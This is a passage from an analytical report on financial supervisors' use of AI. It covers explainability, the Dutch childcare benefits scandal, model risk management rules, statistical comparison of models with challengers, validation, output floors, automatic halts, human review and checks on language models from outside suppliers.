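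The Cambridge survey's fieldwork took place between October 2025 and January 2026, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026), so authorities' use of AI has probably grown since.

### Whose problem the explanation is

Regulators care more about explanations than the firms they regulate do. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 78% of regulators rated explainability as critical or important, but only 37% of firms were concerned about opacity as an operational risk. Half of the firms had adopted methods for explaining their models, but AI suppliers thought that more than half of their clients had little or no expertise in such methods. A bank with so little expertise could easily make the kind of mistake in SHAP settings that spoiled the explanations in FinRegLab's tests.

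Regulators and firms also disagree about who should be responsible for an AI system. Regulators most often put the main responsibility on the regulated firm (38%), but only 18% of firms agree. Firms most often want to decide responsibility case by case (35%). A supervisor who asks a bank to explain its model may therefore find that the bank thinks the supplier should explain it.

But many authorities, like the banks, rely on models from outside suppliers. Garvey and colleagues report that 65% of regulators build their internal tools on suppliers' foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and that 48% use OpenAI's. One expert told Boeddu and colleagues that suppliers often can't explain how their complex algorithms work either. An authority that holds a bank fully responsible for a model it bought would have trouble meeting the same standard.

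The Cambridge SupTech Lab warns that developing a neural network in-house doesn't make it any easier to follow. It does let the authority's own analysts test the model, but they may not know how. In the 2025 suptech survey, 54% of authorities said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models.

### Four tools and the people who act on them

Fernández and colleagues describe several tools that show how differently an authority can use AI advice.

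| Tool | Input | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veridic, France's ACPR | Information documents for life insurance products | A ranking of products by complexity | Insurance supervisors |
| Disclosure analysis, Italy's CONSOB | Disclosures for green bonds | Sustainability claims that may be misleading | Analysts |
| Risk agent, an unnamed central bank | Information on supervised firms | High-risk areas and suggested next steps | Analysts |
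| Virtual assistants, Bank of Portugal and Banco de Moçambique | A citizen's question and the national rules | An answer in plain language | The citizen |

Veridic is the easiest of these to rely on without a full explanation. It extracts the product's characteristics from each document and uses machine learning to classify them. If it ranks a simple product as complex, a supervisor can open the document and see the mistake, losing only a little time. Ranking a complex product as simple is a worse mistake, because the supervisor then has no reason to open the document.

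CONSOB, which regulates Italy's securities markets, worked with the University of Trento to develop a tool that looks for claims that make a bond seem greener than it is. According to Fernández and colleagues, the tool cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes. An analyst can identify false alarms by checking flagged claims against the disclosure, but to find out what the tool misses, someone also has to read disclosures that it passed.

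CONSOB could do this and still save time. Suppose an authority has 100 disclosures. Reading them all would take 400 hours, and the tool would need about 17. If analysts also reread ten at random in full, the total rises to about 57 hours. That sample has a 90% chance of including at least one miss if the tool overlooks misleading claims in 20 of the 100 disclosures, but only a 42% chance if it overlooks them in five. Rereading 30 would raise the 42% to 84% and the total to 137 hours, about a third of the time needed to read everything.

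The central bank's agent is harder to check. It identifies a supervised firm's riskiest areas and suggests what analysts should do next, which has cut a review from a week to less than a day. It also raises issues that people reviewing by hand might miss. The analysts still decide, but if the bank has used the time saved to assign each of them more firms, they have no time to look for what the agent left out. Danielsson and Uthemann predicted that advice would become the decision in this way. The time saved doesn't show that this has happened at the bank, because the analysts may spend some of it on their own checks.

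No official checks the virtual assistants' answers before people use them. Each assistant retrieves passages from the national rules and then writes an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes answers easier to check if the assistant shows the passages. But a citizen who asks whether a bank may charge a certain fee is less able than a supervisor to notice if the passage is about a different kind of account.

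Other authorities use AI to act directly against firms. CGAP describes how Australia's securities regulator uses it to find illegal or misleading investment promotions online and people who give financial advice on social media without a licence. The findings lead to takedowns and public alerts. In India, a pilot involving CGAP used language analysis to identify harmful, unregulated lending apps, which were then put on a watch list. Being on such a list can ruin a small lender even if the regulator never issues a formal decision.

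### Time saved and errors unreported

Fernández and colleagues report the gains from the Italian tool and the central bank's agent in hours. These figures don't show whether either tool finds more real problems than staff did before, or how many false alarms it produces. The authorities may not know either. In the survey by Garvey and colleagues, 63% of regulators said the value of AI was hard to measure.

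Authorities also publish little that would let outsiders judge their use of AI. Resch reports that 5% of authorities in the 2025 survey, about seven, publish transparency reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions, and that 6% carry out regular ethical audits. Only 8.1% named algorithmic bias as a challenge. She suspects that such risks go unreported because so few authorities look for them. This fits what Garvey and colleagues, cited by CGAP, found: 59% of authorities don't monitor AI for discrimination or systemic bias.

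Lists of tools can't fill this gap. Fernández and colleagues draw on a catalogue of 390 suptech tools, of which 304 involve AI. About 61% of the AI tools are in use, compared with 76% of the tools without AI, and the remaining AI tools are prototypes or trials. Digital Transformation Solutions, which owns the catalogue, helped write the article. The catalogue is useful for seeing what authorities have tried, but an authority that abandoned a tool because it flagged the wrong banks has little reason to report it. The same caution applies to the real-world examples in the BIS's October 2025 report on how authorities use AI for policy purposes.

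Some secrecy is reasonable, because firms could exploit the gaps if a supervisor published exactly which kinds of misconduct its software misses. But the supervisor can still publish overall rates, such as the share of last year's alerts that led to a confirmed breach, and show the details to an auditor or another authority.

### Supervisors who ignore the tool and supervisors who lean on it

Officials told Boeddu and colleagues about staff relying on AI too much and too little. Several authorities had introduced AI tools as optional pilots, outside the normal supervisory process, and found that staff hardly used them. FinTech Global's *Gen AI adoption in supervision faces key challenges* (2025) also reports that some supervisory staff are wary of AI output because it is sometimes inaccurate. Their caution may be sensible, but without error rates nobody can tell whether they are rejecting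 good advice or bad.

Many of those interviewed were more worried that supervisors who depend on AI will lose the ability to work without it, especially those who are new to the job. Boeddu and colleagues give the example of judging whether a firm treats its customers fairly. No formula settles that question, so supervisors learn to answer it by practising on real cases. A new supervisor who starts every case from the software's assessment gets less practice and will be worse at noticing when the assessment is wrong.

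The tools that authorities had put into regular use all supported work that staff already did well, with reliable data, which helps with both problems. One authority built a model to find outliers in a monitoring process that had been running for several years. Another made a chatbot that answers questions about a risk assessment method its staff had already tested. Staff already knew what a sensible result looked like, so they could compare the AI's output with it. An authority that adopts AI because it has never managed to supervise an area properly can't make that comparison.

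One authority limited its use of AI to small tasks such as summarising documents and taking minutes. This keeps any single mistake small, although Boeddu and colleagues think it can work only as a short-term strategy.

Several authorities insist that supervisors keep the final say over AI-assisted decisions and be able to explain their reasons. A supervisor can do this by citing what inspectors found, even if nobody can explain the model's warning. The interviews show that authorities have adopted the principle, but not how often supervisors overrule a tool or how often they are right to.

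### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents can claim a benefit that covers part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. The tax authority pays it in advance and later recovers any overpayment. From 2013, the authority used a risk classification model to decide which claims its staff should check by hand. The model, trained on earlier claims, scored each new claim for the risk of error. For some years, its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

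Staff at the Dutch tax authority received the claims that its model scored highest. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that staff got no information about why a score was high, so they couldn't see whether a family's claim had reached them because of nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory.

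The model had little to do with what happened to parents after a check. The tax authority read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove all their costs for a year had no right to any of that year's benefit. Under this rule, a parent who had received €10,000 and lacked proof of €500 in costs owed the full €10,000. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. If officials decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused the parent an affordable payment plan. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

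Officials also selected some of the victims without the model. After reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were defrauding the benefits system, politicians demanded tougher action, and the tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud. In 2014 the team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childminding agency, which it suspected of fraud. It treated the parents as suspects without examining each case properly. When parents later asked for their files, officials gave them some pages almost entirely blacked out.

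The repayment rule accounts for most of the financial damage, while the opaque model contributed to the discrimination. If the tax authority had selected claims at random but kept its other policies, it would still have ruined families over small gaps in their paperwork, though it would not have singled out foreigners. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the €500 that a parent couldn't prove, the selection would still have been discriminatory, but far fewer families would have fallen into debt.

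An explanation of each score might have exposed that discrimination sooner, since an official who repeatedly saw nationality among the reasons could have objected. But the model's developers already knew that nationality was an input. With access to a list of inputs from the start, the data protection authority could have known it too, without any method for explaining individual scores.

The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020 blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. Parents, a lawyer, journalists and a few members of parliament had worked for years to bring the case that far, and they persisted because the losses were so large. A model that sent inspectors to the wrong banks every year would waste public money and miss real problems, but no group of victims would have the same reason to uncover the error.

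## Supervisory rules and checks that can stand in for a full explanation

If an authority's model sends inspectors to the wrong banks, the authority can't count on outsiders to notice, so it has to look for the errors itself. Supervisors already require banks to do this with their own models through model risk management, a set of rules and routines for validating, documenting, monitoring and withdrawing models. Many of these checks work on a model that nobody can explain, but a strict reading of the rules would ban such a model before anyone could check it.

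### What the rules require

In Occasional Paper 24 of the Financial Stability Institute, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model rules from Britain, Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Only a couple of these rules mention explainability, but the rest are hard to comply with if a model can't be explained. Directors are supposed to understand a model well enough to challenge it, and developers have to document its assumptions and logic. Staff who didn't build the model must judge whether its design is sound, which is difficult if nobody knows what the model has learned.

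Taken literally, these rules exclude deep neural networks. A developer can document how the bank trained the network, but not the logic that leads from a borrower's records to a score. The rules also demand the most explanation for models with high risk ratings, and a lack of explainability tends to raise the rating. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls it a paradox that rules meant to control risk could deprive banks of better tools for managing it.

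Two of the five countries have since changed their rules. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank may still need to examine the theory behind some models. For others, it may be more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with alternatives. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The OCC, which supervises America's national banks, also withdrew a handbook that called for judging whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use.

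The revised guidance does not cover generative AI or agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for these, which creates no new requirements for banks. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), examiners may consider how well a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs, but also how much harm a mistake would do and whether the bank could reverse it. A simple program that can start payments might therefore count as riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

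OSFI, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, will apply its *Guideline E-23* from May 2027. Under the guideline, firms should decide how much explainability each model needs and whether a black box calls for alternative controls. A firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating measures in place or if the people involved with the model justify using it. The second option looks lax, because a persuasive memo could get a weak model approved with no extra protection.

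The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) similarly allows insurers to compensate for low explainability with measures such as human oversight and better data management, as long as they don't rely on one measure alone. Where the risks are high, insurers could choose a simpler model, or base decisions on the simple model and use the complex one only to challenge its results. A bank supervisor could do the same by using the leverage rule to choose which banks to inspect and asking staff to review the cases where the opaque model gives a different result.

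### Waivers for clearly better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to acknowledge that a bank may have to trade some explainability for accuracy. Under their proposal, developers would first have to justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one, called a challenger, in a variety of scenarios. If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could waive part of its explainability standard.

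The waiver would apply only if the model falls slightly short of the standard, and the supervisor would consider how risky the model's use is. In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and automatic halts. For uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, it would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues present these safeguards as sensible practice but do not report tests of how well each works.

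They are more cautious about models that calculate a bank's capital. A ban on complex models would remove an incentive to develop better ones, so they suggest that supervisors could allow complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or limit how far the results can reduce a bank's capital.

The proposal gives no way to measure how far a model falls short of the standard, and CDBF urges caution about the idea of a gap that is "not too great". A supervisor could define an acceptable gap more clearly by listing the questions a bank must be able to answer about any model. For a credit model, these might include which inputs mattered most to a particular refusal and how the score responds when they change. A bank that couldn't identify the main reasons for a refusal wouldn't qualify for a waiver, but one that could answer these questions might, even if it couldn't describe the network's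 inner workings.

Waivers may also reward complexity. A bank with a readable model has to meet the full standard, while a competitor whose model can't meet it gets relief. The competitor also has a reason to build a poor challenger, since that makes its own model look better. Rudin argues that a good readable model often exists, but that is of little use if the search is left to banks that benefit from not finding one.

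A supervisor could reduce this problem by having an independent team build the challenger with the same data and as much time as the bank's developers had. It could also make each waiver expire after a few years, so that the bank has to repeat the comparison against newer readable models. Limiting the capital a bank can save would make complexity less profitable, but it would also weaken the incentive to improve models, an incentive that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to preserve.

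### Is 16 out of 20 better than 12 out of 20?

Comparing a model with a challenger is easy when there are plenty of cases, but the invented example of 1,000 banks has only 20 cases of distress in a year. The opaque model catches 16 of them and the leverage rule catches 12, so the model appears clearly better.

To find out how much of this could be luck, a statistician would calculate a confidence interval for each hit rate. This is a range of true rates that fit the result, and a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a version that works reasonably well for small samples:

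limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed hit rate, n is the number of distressed banks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the model, with p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. For the rule, with p = 0.6, it runs from about 39% to 78%. The intervals overlap between 58% and 78%, so the model and the rule might both have a true hit rate of 70%.

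The overlap doesn't settle the matter, because the two intervals are calculated as if the results came from different banks, when the model and the rule were tested on the same 20 cases. A bank that both catch, or both miss, is no evidence of which is better, so a paired test called McNemar's test counts only the banks that one caught and the other missed. If the model and the rule are equally good, each of these banks is equally likely to have been caught by either.

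The totals of 16 and 12 are compatible with five different overlaps. The last column gives the chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods are equally good.

| Both catch | Only the model catches | Only the rule catches | Both miss | Chance of such a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12.5% |
| 11 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 21.9% |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 28.9% |
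| 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 34.4% |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 38.8% |

In the first row, all four coin tosses favour the model. The chance of that is 1 in 16, and the chance of all four favouring the same method, whichever it is, is 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Statisticians usually want this figure below 5%, so even the most favourable overlap isn't enough to show that the model is better. The model would need to catch at least six banks that the rule misses, without missing any that the rule catches.

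Under the paired test, the authority might also have to wait years for enough evidence. If a second year repeated the first row exactly, the chance would fall to 0.8%. If the overlap were as in the last row, the authority would need four identical years to get below 5%. Five authorities with similar banks could get below 5% in one year by pooling their results. All these calculations are somewhat optimistic, because banks often get into trouble together, for instance when property prices fall, so 20 distressed banks may provide less evidence than 20 independent cases would.

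The best guess is still that the model catches more than the rule, even though it failed the test. An authority choosing where to send its inspectors can reasonably act on that guess, because a wasted visit does little harm. To get a waiver, however, the bank has to prove that its model is better, and on this single year of results the model would fail the standard proposed by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

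Evidence builds up quickly for frequent tasks. If a model and a rule were tested on the same 2,000 misreported loans, and the model caught 80% and the rule 60%, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 78% to 82% and 58% to 62%. The model would be clearly better on loans of this kind, however many of the loans both had caught.

Crisis advice, by contrast, offers few cases to test. Twenty countries would have only about nine financial crises in 20 years. Even a model that predicted all nine would pass the paired test only if the simple method had missed at least six of them. Neither a better explanation method nor a larger computer would change this. An authority that wants AI advice in a crisis has to check it some other way, for instance by having the system cite figures and documents that officials can verify in the time they have.

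### Independent validation

An independent validator can find mistakes that the developers missed or would rather not disclose. For example, the validator might find that the training data contain information from after the date of the prediction, or that the bank tried ten versions of the model and submitted the one that required the least capital. The validator can discover either problem without an explanation of how the model works, but needs the data, the code and a record of the rejected versions. RIVM's check of the Dutch nitrogen calculator likewise found unexplained choices of emission figures.

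Validators can share the developers' blind spots, especially if they trained in the same methods and use the same data. OSFI expects the review to be independent of development, but lets firms use their own staff or outside reviewers. The Federal Reserve's guidance puts less weight on reviewers' place in the organisation than on how rigorous they are. It calls for reviewers with enough expertise to challenge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. Influence may be the hardest of these to secure, since a junior analyst who finds a flaw in a director's favourite project may be unable to get it fixed.

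### Repeat runs and trial periods

A repeatability test runs the same case more than once, or with trivial changes, and compares the results. It is useful for language models because their answers vary. But a few runs of one case aren't enough. If a model gives a case a different rating in one run out of ten, five runs will all agree about 59% of the time. An authority should repeat the test on many cases, including borderline ones, where the rating is most likely to change.

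A model can also be consistently wrong. The supplier may offer a setting that turns off random word choice, which can make answers more repeatable without making them more accurate. Repeat runs are therefore a good way to detect an unreliable system, but they can't confirm that its answers are right.

In a trial period, the authority records the model's advice without using it, then compares it with what happened. This is a stronger test than a back-test, because nobody could have built the outcomes into the model. It also lets officials see whether a warning was right, which they can't do once they have acted on it. Officials should store the advice where the staff who supervise the banks it covers can't see it, or it may influence them.

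To gather this evidence, the authority has to ignore warnings that may be right. Under the costs assumed earlier, using the leverage rule instead of the model for another year loses the equivalent of 200 inspections if conditions are normal and saves 300 if they change. A year's trial also yields only 20 cases of distress, too few to prove that the model is better, as the paired test showed. The trial is more likely to expose a serious fault, such as a hit rate of 30% in a model that had 80% in the back-test.

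Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If the need is urgent, the American guidance allows them to use the model earlier, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. An authority could compromise similarly by using the model to choose ten of the 60 banks in its first year.

### Monitoring for changed conditions

Monitoring software can compare this year's data with the training data and raise an alarm if they differ. IAIS recommends such alerts, along with tests on rare cases and extreme conditions. Comparing the data misses changes in what the figures mean, as the example of depositors with banking apps showed. The authority therefore also has to check forecasts against actual results, which for a one-year forecast means waiting a year.

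Small numbers are a problem here too. Suppose the model's true hit rate is 80%, and the authority reviews the model in any year it catches 12 or fewer of 20 distressed banks. If the hit rate held steady, this would happen in only 3% of years. But if it fell to 60%, the model would still catch more than 12 banks in about 42% of years, and the authority would not notice the decline. If it fell to 20%, a review would follow almost every time, but only after the authority had missed about 16 of the 20 banks.

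The authority can get an earlier warning by tracking outcomes more common than distress, such as whether inspectors find serious problems at the banks the model flags. These findings arrive within weeks, but they cover only the banks that inspectors visit, so the authority should also send some inspectors to banks with low scores. Under Canada's guideline, firms should decide in advance what result counts as a breach and what to do if the model gets worse or fails. Deciding in advance makes it harder for staff to explain away poor results.

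### Output floors

An output floor limits how far a model's result may fall below that of a standard formula. Basel III introduced one for banks' internal models and removed the most advanced modelling options for certain kinds of risk. A floor works even if nobody understands the model, so Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a stricter one for complex AI.

Suppose the standard formula gives €12 billion for the bank that could choose among models with capital estimates from €8 billion to €12 billion. With a floor of 75%, the bank must hold €9 billion even if it submits the €8 billion model. With a floor of 90%, it must hold €10.8 billion, so it gains much less by choosing the model with the lowest estimate. The floor limits the damage whether the low estimate results from an honest error, bad luck or self-interest. It is meant for cases like the German banks that reported lower default rates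 than their own interest rates implied.

But the bank may really need €12 billion, and then even the stricter floor leaves it €1.2 billion short. The standard formula may also be wrong. A floor also treats a safe bank like one that only claims to be safe, so if the true figure is €8 billion, the bank has to hold more capital than it needs and gains nothing from measuring its risk accurately. It may then replace its safest loans with riskier ones that require the same capital under the formula. And if the floor applies to the bank's total, a model that badly understates the risk of one portfolio can go unnoticed as long as the others bring the total above the floor.

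An authority can build something similar into its own tools. For instance, it could reserve 15 of its 60 visits for the 15 banks with the least capital relative to assets, regardless of how the model scores them. In an ordinary year, this might waste a few visits. If conditions change and the model fails, inspectors will still visit some of the banks that the leverage rule would flag.

### Automatic halts

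A circuit breaker or kill switch stops a system under conditions specified in advance. An authority could, for example, suspend its model if the model flags more than 150 banks in a month, or if interest rates move outside the range in the training data. IAIS wants insurers to design their systems so that they fail safely or pass the case to a person when conditions are unfamiliar. Regulators have become more interested in such controls as banks adopt AI agents. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes American regulators asking banks how they can shut down autonomous systems.

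A halt works only for conditions that someone anticipated and can measure. It won't stop a model that gives wrong answers in the normal range. It can also shut the model off at the worst moment, because a real crisis produces the extreme figures that trigger it. In the invented example, this would be an advantage, because the leverage rule catches 10 distressed banks in a year of changed conditions and the model only 4. But the authority benefits only if it can switch to the rule, which requires current data and staff who remember how to use it. OSFI recommends keeping retired models for a time as a benchmark or fallback. An authority could go further and run one inspection round a year without the AI, which would also show whether new staff have learned to work without it.

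An AI system that only gives advice is much easier to stop than one that acts. If an authority's software has already published a warning about a lender, switching it off won't bring back the lender's customers. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the OCC's considerations include whether a bank has procedures for reversing harmful actions and records good enough to reconstruct those actions. An authority should require a person's approval before its software takes an action the authority can't reverse.

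### Human review that is more than a signature

A human reviewer can use facts that the model lacks, such as a parent company's promise not to withdraw its deposits. But review can become a formality, and the experiments on AI advice show that people often accept wrong answers. Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help, because each may assume the other has checked.

An authority can check whether its reviewers properly examine proposals by tracking how often they approve them. Suppose staff propose a capital increase for each of the 60 banks on the model's list. Only 16 of the warnings are right, so a reviewer who approves all 60 increases has almost certainly not examined them properly. A very high rejection rate is also a warning sign. OSFI lists excessive overrides among the reasons for retiring a model, since staff who keep rejecting its advice may have noticed that it no longer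 works.

The authority can also plant old cases in which the advice was wrong, with the names removed, among reviewers' files. A few are enough to identify the worst reviewers, since someone who detects half of all errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about 3% of the time. Reviewers should know that the authority does this, and managers have to give them enough time. A reviewer who gets ten minutes for a file that takes two hours to read will miss errors because of the workload, however skilled they are.

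Reviewers also need to be able to reject advice without risking their careers. If officials must write a five-page justification to reject the model's advice but need only sign to accept it, most will sign. The authority could ask for the same short explanation in both cases, based on the bank's records rather than on the model's score. The bank and a court could then examine the official's reasons, although an official could still write them to fit the model's conclusion.

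### Appeals correct only one kind of error

An appeal lets a firm point out mistakes the authority missed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that existing model rules largely neglect the people affected by a model's output. They mention some exceptions, including Singapore's principles for financial firms, under which customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions that affect them, appeal them and request a review. IAIS recommends logging a system's significant activity, partly because people can't get a mistake corrected if nobody can reconstruct what happened.

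Firms appeal only if a decision hurts them. In the invented example, any of the 44 sound banks on the model's list might complain, but the four distressed banks that the model missed have no reason to. If the authority adjusted its model only in response to successful appeals, the model would gradually become too lenient. A large bank can also hire lawyers and statisticians to appeal, while a small lender may accept a wrong decision because contesting it would cost more. Successful appeals therefore help an authority find faults, but it can't estimate its error rate from them.

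The person who hears the appeal should not just run the same model again, since that would repeat the mistake. Examining the bank's records afresh takes longer, but it lets the bank win on grounds that the model has no input for.

### Language models from outside suppliers

Few authorities can see how their language models were trained. The rules that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed differ on how to handle this. In the United Arab Emirates, a firm must not treat a supplier's model as fit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand the model. Japan's guidance accepts validation based on the best information available. The old American guidance accepted that banks might have to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the results change, and on comparing the model with others. The new guidance treats validating suppliers' models and monitoring their results as sound practice, but doesn't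 require it.

A strict reading of the Emirati rule would exclude nearly every commercial language model. Under the other approaches, the authority can still run many checks without the training data.

| Question | Can an authority check this without the training data? |
|---|---|
| Does a summary match the document? | Yes, by comparing the two |
| Does the same file get the same rating twice? | Yes, with repeat runs |
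| Does the rating change with the bank's name? | Yes, by replacing the name |
| Does an update change the results? | Yes, by running a fixed set of files again |
| Can the model predict distress? | Yes, but only with events it can't have read about |
| Did the supplier train it on biased or unlawful material? | No, unless the supplier provides evidence |

The question about distress is the easiest to get wrong. If a language model was trained on recent text, that text probably included reports that Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. When an authority gives the model the bank's 2022 accounts and asks for a forecast, the model may appear to predict the failure while only repeating those reports. Removing the bank's name may not prevent this, because the figures could still identify it. An ordinary back-test therefore can't establish how well a language model forecasts. The authority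 needs a trial period in which it records the advice before anyone knows the outcome.

By the end of that trial, the supplier may have replaced the model. The authority could negotiate a contract that keeps the tested version available for several years, though a small authority may lack the bargaining power. IAIS suggests that insurers also ask for terms such as regular independent audits, information about training data and clear procedures for updates. An authority could copy most of these into its own contracts. It should also plan for the supplier failing or withdrawing the service, as IAIS expects insurers to do.

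Confining a model to documents the authority supplies makes its claims easier to check, but doesn't ensure that it has found all the relevant passages. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the lack of explainability may limit language models to low-risk activities. That limit would allow summaries with page references, even if nobody knew what the model had learned from, but would rule out a rating that leads directly to a higher capital requirement.

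### Could authorities follow their own rules?

*Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) notes that financial authorities face the same risks from AI as the firms they supervise, but it covers only the firms. An authority could easily adopt most of what supervisors require of firms. For example, OSFI's guideline calls for an inventory that gives each significant model's owner, approved uses, known limitations, reviewer and next review date. An authority with a dozen AI tools could compile one in a few weeks, and might identify a tool that has no owner.

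Independent validation is harder for a supervisor to arrange. A bank's validators know that a supervisor may check their work, but nobody routinely checks the supervisor's. More than half of the authorities in the 2025 suptech survey said they couldn't assess or oversee AI tools, so many would struggle to find a qualified reviewer among their own staff. Two authorities could validate each other's models, or a national audit office could validate them. Either arrangement would require access to confidential data about banks, which the law often restricts.

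Authorities also have different incentives from banks. A supervisor does not profit from a model that understates risk, but it may not want to admit that an expensive system has failed or that it raised a bank's capital requirement by mistake. Stricter technical standards would do little about this. It would help if the official who can suspend a tool were not the one who bought it.
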